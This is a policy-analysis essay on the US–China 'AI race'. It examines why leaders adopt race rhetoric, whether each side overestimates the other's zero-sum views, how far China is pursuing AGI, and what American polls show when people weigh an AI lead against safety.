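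In a second experiment, 933 people read about a leader who had warned during the campaign that America was falling behind in technology. In some versions the leader acted on the warning once in office, and in others the leader did nothing. People thought much better of the leader who acted. A leader who did nothing fared slightly better by blaming the other party or saying that the real danger of decline lay elsewhere, but not by saying that technology should never have been a competition and that countries should cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the leader who gave this last explanation 41 points weaker than one who had followed through.

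A politician who wins office by warning about an AI race may therefore find the language hard to give up, whatever his original motive. But the cooperative leader in Schulman's experiment had only an excuse to offer. Voters might think better of a leader who had secured a working agreement, a case the experiment didn't test.

The wider evidence on whether voters reward confrontation is mixed:

- Florida State University's *Research Spotlight* describes research by Kelly Matush on how leaders can gain support at home by antagonising foreigners. After a speech by Benjamin Netanyahu, Israelis who had previously voted for right-wing coalition parties became more supportive of a coalition led by his party.
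- Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, found that militarised disputes with other countries reduce support for national leaders on average.
- Gottfried and Trager, in *A Preference for War*, found that leaders are sometimes most popular when they split a disputed good equally with another country. But aggressive talk by a foreign leader makes moderation less attractive to them, so race talk in Washington could make it harder for a Chinese leader to compromise, and the reverse.

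The political scientist Friedman (2022) argues in *Issue Image Tradeoffs* that voters also judge a leader's personal image, and that following their policy preferences isn't always the best way to improve it. A president could promise to win the AI race because it makes him look strong, even if most voters would prefer him to slow AI down. A poll showing that the public wants caution would then not prove that he was ignoring the public.

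Politicians also need campaign money. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million. According to Transformer, it supports candidates who are "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. A candidate who wants its money has a reason to talk about beating China, whatever voters think. The fund may also choose candidates who already talk that way.

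### Contracts and regulation

Company leaders have warned about Chinese competition when they had something specific to gain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if lawmakers restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged in Tiananmen Square to win favor with the Chinese government.

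The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had already told a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang stood to benefit from the argument, but this doesn't show that it won the contract or increased the budget, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China.

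The argument is also common in fights over regulation. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, and referred to it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

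That is an exaggeration. As Abiri notes, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025 after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the arms race, but the ban never became law.

Companies that agree there is a race often disagree about how to win it. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposes strict export controls and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which uses such chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Each company's view of how to win suits its business, which is some of the best evidence that interests influence how leaders talk about the race. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic's leaders could support the controls for the reason they give, that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

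Abiri explains talk of an AI race mainly in terms of interests. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief makes sense only if moving faster creates a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down a great deal, and if racing without safeguards makes the country more secure. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that any lead gained by dropping safety rules would soon disappear. If every country reasons this way, each gives up its own protection and none gains a lasting advantage, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

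Abiri concludes that the belief in an AI race survives because companies want freedom from oversight, politicians want simple stories, and the public is ready to see competition everywhere. This argument is weaker than his criticism of the policy, because people may hold the belief sincerely even if it is wrong and convenient. Someone who believes in the race could also draw a different lesson from the shrinking gap, which is that America is barely ahead and so must not lose even a month.

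Transformer's account also warrants some caution, because it draws on a paper that the journalist wrote with other critics of the race narrative. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded organisations that helped to shape the Biden administration's policy on China. But readers can check many of the examples, which are public records such as advertisements, testimony and government filings.

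### Speakers who mean it

Transformer accepts that some people who talk about the race believe in it and have legitimate concerns. Werner thinks companies that sell defence services, and their investors, are probably after profit. But she thinks the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-takes-all contest and that the main danger is an adversary winning it. She agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, though she thinks their rhetoric makes conflict more likely.

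It can be hard, even in principle, to tell how much leaders call AI a race because they believe it and how much because it serves their interests. People who believe that the first company to build advanced AI will shape the future are more likely than others to start an AI company. They then have a financial reason to say what they already believed. Others may come to believe this after becoming leaders, because it makes their work seem necessary.

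Leopold Aschenbrenner, who advocates keeping a lead for the sake of safety, started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. A critic could say that he profits from the race, but he also risked money on his own forecast, which people don't usually do with a story they have made up. The investments are good evidence that he expects a boom in AI. They are much weaker evidence that he fears the Chinese government, because the fund could profit from a boom without any geopolitical rivalry.

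Company leaders may also see the world as a race because their own industry is close to being one. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that the leading firms' fight for market share is nearly zero-sum, and that projecting this fight onto nations is tempting but misleading. The email in which Altman worried about Google fits this idea. An executive who spends her days trying to win customers from competitors could sincerely come to think of countries in the same way. The essay offers this as a possible explanation, without direct evidence of what executives think.

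The Biden administration's export controls suggest that commercial interests alone don't explain why leaders talk about an AI race. In October 2022 the administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which cost American chip companies business. One of the officials whose work led to the controls, Jason Matheny, had previously researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Transformer reports that some in the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They may have been wrong about the technology or about China, but someone who believed this would have had good reason to talk about a race even without a commercial interest.

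### Telling the motives apart

Each motive predicts a different pattern in when leaders talk about a race:

| Main motive | When race talk should increase | When it should fade |
|---|---|---|
| Status | After a rival's visible success, even one with little practical importance | When nobody else would learn of the lead |
| Voters and donors | Before elections and in front of the public | In private, or when the leader needs no more votes or donations |
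| Commercial interest | When a contract or a law is at stake | When the company wants Chinese customers |
| Fear of a rival's lead | When there is good evidence that the rival is catching up | When there is good evidence that the rival isn't racing |

Many events fit several rows at once. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was a visible success for a rival, a commercial threat to American companies and a sign that China was catching up. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the model showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hampered American companies regardless of whether China would restrict its own. Any of the four motives could explain his statement.

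Cases are more useful when different motives would lead a leader to say different things. Zuckerberg is one example, because his public attitude to China changed as his needs did. The change suggests commercial interest, though he could have learned something about China in those two years. Researchers could look for the same pattern across many companies by comparing what each one says about China in government filings, letters to investors and internal messages. If executives mention China constantly when they lobby but hardly ever when they plan their own research, they are probably using it mainly as a lobbying argument.

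A statement is also better evidence of what a speaker believes when it goes against the speaker's interests. If Nvidia supported strict export controls, or a laboratory turned down a large defence contract for fear of provoking a dangerous race, we could be more confident that their leaders meant what they said. Presidents in their final term are a partial test of how much voters influence what leaders say, because they can't stand again but still care about their party and their reputation.

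The status motive is the hardest to detect from outside, because a country that leads in AI usually gains security and money along with admiration. Researchers could separate these motives in an experiment that asks officials to choose between an AI programme that would visibly put their country in first place and a secret one that would make it more secure. To test whether fear of decline affects their choice, researchers could first show half of the officials a forecast of a rival overtaking their country.

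## Do rivals overestimate how zero-sum the other side is?

A leader who says that his country must win the AI race implies that the other side sees AI as a contest and wouldn't settle for a shared result, since a race needs a rival who is trying to win. That is a **second-order belief**, a belief about what other people believe. A government could be wrong about its rival's view, and race as a result, even if nobody in that government had a zero-sum view of AI.

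### Guessing what other people believe

Ordinary people seem to regularly overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants. Participants in seven of the studies made this mistake, both in what they said openly and on less direct measures.

Two more studies traced the error to people thinking of others abstractly, as agents who care only about themselves. For example, someone competing with a colleague for a promotion knows his own scruples and loyalties. If he thinks of her only as a competitor, he will overlook hers and expect her to treat his every success as a loss.

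In the remaining three studies, this overestimate made people less cooperative, both in abstract games and in more everyday settings. The effect was statistically significant, though not necessarily large.

The participants were individuals, not governments. Governments might overestimate how zero-sum their rivals are by more, because it is even easier to think of "China" or "Washington" as a single selfish agent than to think of a colleague that way. But governments employ diplomats and spies to find out what rivals want, and a rival government may be more zero-sum than the average stranger, in which case a high estimate would be correct.

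*The Psychology of Asymmetric Zero-Sum Beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2021) found that people are more likely to believe others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense, both in international relations and in everyday life. This asymmetry could lead rivals to overestimate further how zero-sum the other side is. An American who sees no threat to China in an American lead may take Chinese alarm about it as proof that the Chinese think in zero-sum terms, although a Chinese lead would alarm her just as much.

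In an assurance game, such a mistake can start a race between two sides that would both accept restraint. Suppose both countries in the earlier worked example have an enmity of 0.6, but each thinks the other's is 0.9. Each expects the other to race whatever happens, so both race and face a 30% risk of disaster instead of 5%. Home might race even if it judges Rival's enmity correctly, because it thinks Rival has misjudged Home's.

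### Is China sprinting towards superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, makes the best-known case that Americans have misread China. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. His chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) is about the story that China is racing America to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

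*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) discussed the risks of describing AI as a race and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the stronger claim that only one country is in the race Americans usually describe.

Chinese planning documents offer some of the best support for the idea that rivals overestimate how zero-sum the other side is. The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, and according to Transformer it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is mainly about getting AI into existing industries, and its most urgent priority is to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries competed over those technologies,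 but people don't usually think of them as races that one country won.

The Chinese government also does not appear to be sprinting toward AGI. It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion over several funding rounds and a stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration instead. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body.

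There is evidence on the other side, too:

- American alarm began with a real Chinese document, the 2017 plan that set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal is about relative position, whatever China wants to use AI for.
- The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, but it does make AGI a subject of national planning.
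- The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, in an article that Rendall and colleagues cite as a contrary view.
- *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Bank of China's announcement of a one trillion yuan investment in AI, or about $140 billion. It also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

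None of this shows that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. A bank can finance factory robots, and a government can worry about its experts' safety or loyalty, even if there is no secret project. But the spending figures are also weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, since Chinese laboratories may be holding back out of necessity. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them because they have fewer advanced chips and less money.

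Looser US export controls could help settle the question. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If Chinese companies use the added chips to train much larger models, a shortage was probably holding them back. If they mostly use the chips to run AI in factories and hospitals, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account will look stronger.

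The available evidence makes it unlikely that China has been running an all-out state project to build superintelligence, at least in the open, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders are indifferent to who is ahead. Zhang (2026), in an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a contest between the two governments over chips, models, supply chains and technical standards. So it is fair to call the claim that China is sprinting to superintelligence a "fiction", but not the claim that China is a rival.

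The sources that dispute the race are also less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper that Transformer's article is based on, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as three separate confirmations, though they could all be right.

By contrast, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that AGI is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Each therefore has a reason to launch an unfinished system to stop its rival from deploying one. This describes well how governments could race if both saw AGI as a decisive prize. But if Beijing sees AI as more like electricity, the essay describes American fears better than Chinese ones.

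### What might China conclude about America?

Chinese officials could also overestimate how zero-sum the United States is. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A Chinese official who read the report might have thought that the United States had decided to race. But Katzke and Futerman, writing soon afterwards, thought the proposal had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. The usual aim in Washington was still to keep a general technological advantage over China.

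American signals have since become harder to read. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent as "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. A country could lose that contest for customers without losing its security. But Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and American companies are openly trying to build AGI. A Chinese observer who thinks America is racing has plenty of evidence, though much of it concerns companies rather than the government.

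American talk of an AI race may also weaken the people in China who want caution. Samm Sacks, who researches Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark isn't much evidence, but it shows how a false belief about China could become truer. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from the Cambridge essays on the AI arms race, that the race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

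### Which Chinese signals reassure Americans?

If Americans overestimate Chinese hostility, China might be able to correct that impression. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) tested several ways China could try. The surveys, from December 2022, asked about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. They didn't cover AI, but they included people with policymaking experience, which experiments on messages that frame AI as a race rarely do.

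The two political scientists surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and about 1,270 foreign policy experts. The experts included academics, think tank researchers and 255 policymakers who had worked for George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term. Everyone rated the initiative's threat to the United States on a scale from 0 to 6.

Policymakers averaged between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than the other three groups, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Security specialists saw more threat than other experts, and specialists in East Asia saw less.

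These gaps don't show who is right. Policymakers may have seen secret evidence that justifies their concern, or people who expect threats may be more likely to choose careers in national security. But when officials say that everyone in America agrees about China, they may be mistaking their colleagues' views for the country's.

Before giving their ratings, respondents read a short account of a press conference at which China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said concerns about the initiative in Africa were overstated. Some also read one of three reasons. The table shows the differences Lin and Ralston report between each of these groups and the people who read no reason.

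| Wang's reason | Who felt less threatened | Who felt more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts. | Think tank researchers, by 0.50 points | |
| The initiative benefits everyone, including the United States if it joins in. | Republican, security and East Asia experts, by about 0.5 points | |
| America invests in Africa too, so it is only fair to let China do so. | | Policymakers and the public, by about 0.23 points |

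Lin and Ralston call the first reason a costly signal, because debt relief costs China money and a country with aggressive aims would be less willing to pay. The second is the most direct attempt to correct a second-order belief, because Wang calls the initiative "a non-zero-sum enterprise". Half a point is a respectable effect for a sentence or two from a foreign minister whom many of these experts had reason to distrust. But the effect appeared in particular subgroups, and researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

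The appeal to fairness backfired. Lin and Ralston suggest that a demand for equal treatment sounds threatening to people who don't regard the other country as an equal. If so, the problem is more about status than zero-sum belief, because Wang was in effect asking for a higher rank. Chinese complaints about American chip controls could easily backfire in the same way, since they are naturally framed as objections to double standards.

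None of the reasons reassured the policymakers, which is discouraging because their mistakes would matter most. But if Lin and Ralston divided the 255 policymakers evenly, only about 64 read each version, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the same reason, the policymakers' small reaction to the appeal to fairness is less reliable than the public's reaction.

Policymakers may also be too sure of their judgements. Lin and Ralston cite Jeffrey Friedman's study of national security officials, in which statements that participants gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. In the worked example, a country with an enmity of 0.6 should hold back if there is at least a 29% chance that its rival will do the same. An official who is 90% sure that China is racing sees only a 10% chance of restraint, so she will favour racing. If she should be only 58%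 sure, the chance of restraint is 42% and her country should hold back. Friedman's figure is an average over many statements and may not apply to judgements about Chinese AI, but it shows that overconfidence alone could lead a country to race.

### What do people in China think?

It is hard to tell whether Americans misjudge Chinese opinion, because there is little good evidence of what Chinese opinion is. China Brief's *Survey* (2024) reports answers collected in April 2024 from 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

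| Statement or question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society. | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI. | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. | 26% | 61% |
| Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems? | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race. | 17% | 64% |

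The students were optimistic about AI but still wanted the government to control it. Most also doubted that AI would be safe unless China and the United States cooperated. This suggests that they didn't see every American gain as a loss for China, although a person could believe that cooperation is necessary for safety and still want China to lead.

An earlier Chinese survey, by the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, found a similar combination. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models that provide social services. Chinese citizens who oppose a pause may therefore be willing to accept other limits.

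These students are not typical of people in China, though some of them may go on to run its ministries and AI companies. They had to provide their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which could have made them careful about what they said. The two answers that matter most here, support for regulation and support for cooperation with America, match the government's position, as China Brief acknowledges. The survey is also more than two years old, and students may have become more worried about AI since then.

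It also didn't ask whether AI is zero-sum, or what the students thought Americans believed. A better study would ask people in both countries whether one country's progress in AI must hurt the other, and then ask them to guess how people in the other country answered. The difference between the guesses and the real answers would measure the second-order error directly. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting such errors by telling people what others think. Researchers could do that with half the participants and see whether they became more willing to support an agreement on AI. This would be harder with officials, who have reasons not to reveal their views to a rival.

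### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Reuters reported that Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but the Chinese statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

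The choice of name has several possible explanations. If China thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology, it would naturally prefer the plainer name and might find the American one strange. If China is secretly trying to build superintelligence, it would also prefer the plainer name, to avoid promising talks about its most advanced systems. Or Chinese officials may simply not have wanted to adopt an American president's phrase. Americans could therefore take the name as evidence for their existing view, whether or not they believed China was secretly racing to build superintelligence.

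Beijing also has to guess what Washington means. Washington may have chosen the term "Super Intelligence" because it wants to discuss the risk of losing control of such systems, which would give both sides a reason to hold back. But Chinese officials could also conclude that the Americans are trying to build superintelligence.

A country that intended to race could also agree to talk, so agreeing is not a costly signal in Lin and Ralston's sense. Xi and Joe Biden had already discussed AI in November 2023, and their governments held a first round of talks on AI safety in May 2024. The next exchange under the new agreement is due by November 2026. If either government used the incident channel to admit a serious failure in one of its own systems, that would be better evidence of its intentions than either name, because the admission would reduce its prestige and might help its rival.

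## What do people choose when asked to weigh an AI lead against safety?

Most Americans agree that their country should lead the world in AI, and most also want companies to develop it carefully. Pollsters can make the public look eager for either the lead or safety, depending on whether they ask only about leading, about several goals at once, or about a choice between leading and safety.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) both include the simplest question, which is how important it is for the United States to lead. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked people to rate a list of goals for AI policy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* gives the results. Other pollsters made people choose. Fox News (2025) offered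 a choice between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead. The polling firm Change Research asked about stricter rules that might make America lose its lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The news organisation Politico asked about slowing down and possibly falling behind, according to Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

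| Kind of question | Sponsor and date | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership alone | RAND, March–April 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10? | 37% answered 10 |
| Leadership alone | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very important |
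| Several goals | AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | US adults | How important is each of these goals for the government? | Human control of AI: about 80% extremely or very important. Competing with China: slightly under 50% |
| Trade-off | Fox News, December 2025 | About 1,000 registered voters | Should the priority be careful development, or rapid advancement to keep a lead? | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| Trade-off | Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Should there be stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China? | A majority wanted stricter rules |
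| Trade-off | Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk? | Split |

The pollsters differed in how plainly they told respondents that caution could mean losing the AI lead. Fox News didn't tell voters that careful development would lose America its lead, and four in five chose careful development. Change Research told its respondents that stricter rules might lose the lead, and most still wanted the rules. Politico asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind, and its respondents were divided. Support for caution may therefore shrink as the risk to the lead becomes clearer, but three polls can't establish that. They also differ in date and sample, and stricter rules are a milder request than slowing down.

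### A lead that costs nothing

RAND describes its result as "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win at AI. It stresses that 72% of people rated the importance of leading at 6 or more out of 10. A 6 shows only mild support, but about 56% answered 8 or more, so RAND's figures do support the claim that most Americans think leadership is important.

In Pew's survey, 22% of respondents said that leading was extremely important, well below the 37% who chose 10 in RAND's survey. But another 21% said "very important" and 34% "somewhat important", which makes 77% in all, slightly more than the 72% in RAND's survey. Whether the public seems to have changed its mind between 2025 and 2026 therefore depends on which answers are counted. The scales also differed. RAND labelled the top of its scale as critical to the national interest, which may have encouraged patriotic people to choose it.

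Neither question asked people to give anything up. Someone could rate American leadership in AI, cancer research and football at 10 each without saying what she would sacrifice for any of them.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) shows who cares most about leading:

| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | China is ahead in developing AI |
|---|---|---|
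| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 54% | 30% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 34% | 43% |
| Men | 50% | 31% |
| Women | 36% | 41% |

Age made an even larger difference. Leading was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over, but to only 26% of those under 30.

The wish to lead was weakest in the groups that most often think China is ahead, which suggests that it isn't mainly alarm at falling behind. But group averages can mislead, because the Democrats who think China is ahead might still be the Democrats who care most about catching up. A third of Americans also said they weren't sure which country was ahead, so many people may want to lead without having a view on who is winning.

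### Familiarity with AI and fear of China

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. Overall, the answers were almost identical, with 38% answering 10 and 72% answering 6 or more. This similarity could suggest that wanting America to lead and not wanting China to lead are the same attitude.

Valuing American leadership in AI and worrying about Chinese leadership seem to be partly separate attitudes. People who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, considered American leadership more important, even after RAND adjusted for sex, education and age. But they were not clearly more or less worried about Chinese leadership. If the two questions measured the same thing, familiarity should have been related to both in the same way. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle,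 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the two answers, which means they share only about a third of their variation.

RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, and that their worry about a Chinese lead comes from a general view of China as a competitor rather than from fears about AI. If so, much of the enthusiasm for leadership would be about absolute outcomes. This is plausible, but RAND didn't ask people for their reasons. People who love technology may both use more AI and want their country to excel at it. Using ChatGPT also teaches people little about Chinese missiles or surveillance, so a person could fear those uses of AI without being familiar with any of the applications on RAND's list.

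### Competing with China as one goal among several

In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

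People rated each of the six goals separately, so they could have called all of them extremely important, including both human control and competition with China. Even so, competition with China came last.

The share who thought competing with China was highly important was close to the 43% in Pew's survey, so asking about other goals may not have changed how much people cared about the contest. On its own, 43% can suggest that the public wants to win, but comparing it with the 80% figure suggests that people have other priorities.

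In a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults, 58% thought it very important to keep America's technological edge over China, but only 39% thought the same of limiting China's influence in the world (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025). An edge is relative by definition, but many of those who want one evidently don't want it as part of a general effort to limit China's influence.

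The Chicago Council also found that 62% thought it very important to avoid a military conflict with China. Democrats put avoiding conflict ahead of the technological edge, by 71% to 57%, while Republicans put the edge first, by 68% to 58%. The question was about high technology in general, so people might rank AI differently.

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on another poll, in which more people supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than believed America must lead China in technology. This poll needs more caution because the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose jobs AI threatens, paid for it. The finding agrees with AP-NORC's, so there is no special reason to doubt it. The campaign also claims that AI is "a vote-moving issue", but such a campaign would like politicians to believe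 that, and none of the polls in the table tested it.

### Careful or fast

Fox News asked voters whether the top priority for American AI policy should be "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States".

Respondents chose care over speed by 80% to 19%, but the question paired speed with leading and care with safety. Someone who wanted to be careful and stay ahead had to pick one, and would probably have picked care, since that answer didn't mention falling behind. The 80% must include some people who would be appalled to see China ahead.

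Five months later, Fox News asked a similar question that didn't mention a rival. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% of voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public first and 19% wanted it to promote innovation. The percentages are the same as in December, which suggests that mentioning China did not increase support for speed.

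But different people seem to have supported speed in the two surveys. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favour caution (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May the age gap was reversed, with 88% of the oldest voters choosing to protect the public, compared with 66% of the youngest. Older voters may be drawn to a lead over China but not to innovation for its own sake, and younger voters the reverse. That would fit the large age gap in Pew's survey. The evidence is weak, because each poll had only about 1,000 respondents and the wording changed in other ways. Still, an unchanged total doesn't prove that naming a rival has no effect, because opposite shifts among older and younger voters could cancel out.

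Change Research came closer to stating the real downside of caution, and Swartz sensibly concludes that voters hold both priorities. In a survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, most wanted to keep America's lead in AI and to slow China's progress. Most supporters of each party also preferred stricter rules at home, even if the rules made American companies less competitive. In April 2026 the stated downside was that China might take the lead. A majority of all voters again chose stricter rules, but Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The mention of China, or a year of hearing Trump argue against regulation, may have put some Republicans off.

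### A real possibility of destruction

The Politico poll took place from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down. The firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown behind the headline figure of 63% who thought AI could destroy humanity:

- 17% thought that AI would almost certainly do so.
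- 20% saw a significant risk.
- 26% saw a moderate risk.

The largest group chose the mildest of these answers. Blaze Media also divides respondents by how they voted in 2024. Its figures add up to 61% of those on the right and 72% of those on the left who saw at least a moderate risk.

Asked to choose, 48% wanted to pause and 31% to continue. The pause would apply to more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. On the right, 44% wanted a pause and 40% did not, compared with 58% and 28% on the left. Politico found that people were also divided on whether slowing down was acceptable if America might fall behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

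Much of the gap between right-wing and left-wing voters in support for a pause could reflect the gap in how dangerous they think AI is. On both sides, the share who wanted a pause was smaller than the share who saw at least a moderate risk, by 17 points on the right and 14 on the left. The similarity of these differences doesn't quite support the idea that right-wing voters see the danger but put winning first.

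It is also not irrational to think that AI might destroy humanity and still hesitate to slow down. As in an assurance game, the best answer can depend on what China will do, which respondents have to guess because the question doesn't specify it.

The verb in a poll question also matters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause is a temporary stop, so polls about pausing and about slowing down may find different majorities in the same public.

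An older poll did include a cautious option that didn't require trusting China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans how the United States should use its advantage in AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50% wanted to use it to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option is a version of the argument for keeping a lead for the sake of safety.

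The AI Policy Institute campaigns for "a more cautious path", though, and its wording favored caution. In another question, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could choose it out of concern for national security. The 75% is close to the 80% from Fox News, which has no comparable campaign to promote, but neither figure measures the share of Americans who would accept second place.

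### Wanting to lead and wanting partners

Sargent and colleagues used RAND's survey to examine whether people who want America to lead also reject international cooperation. When asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety, 48% of people answered 10 out of 10. The survey then asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The choices included the American government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

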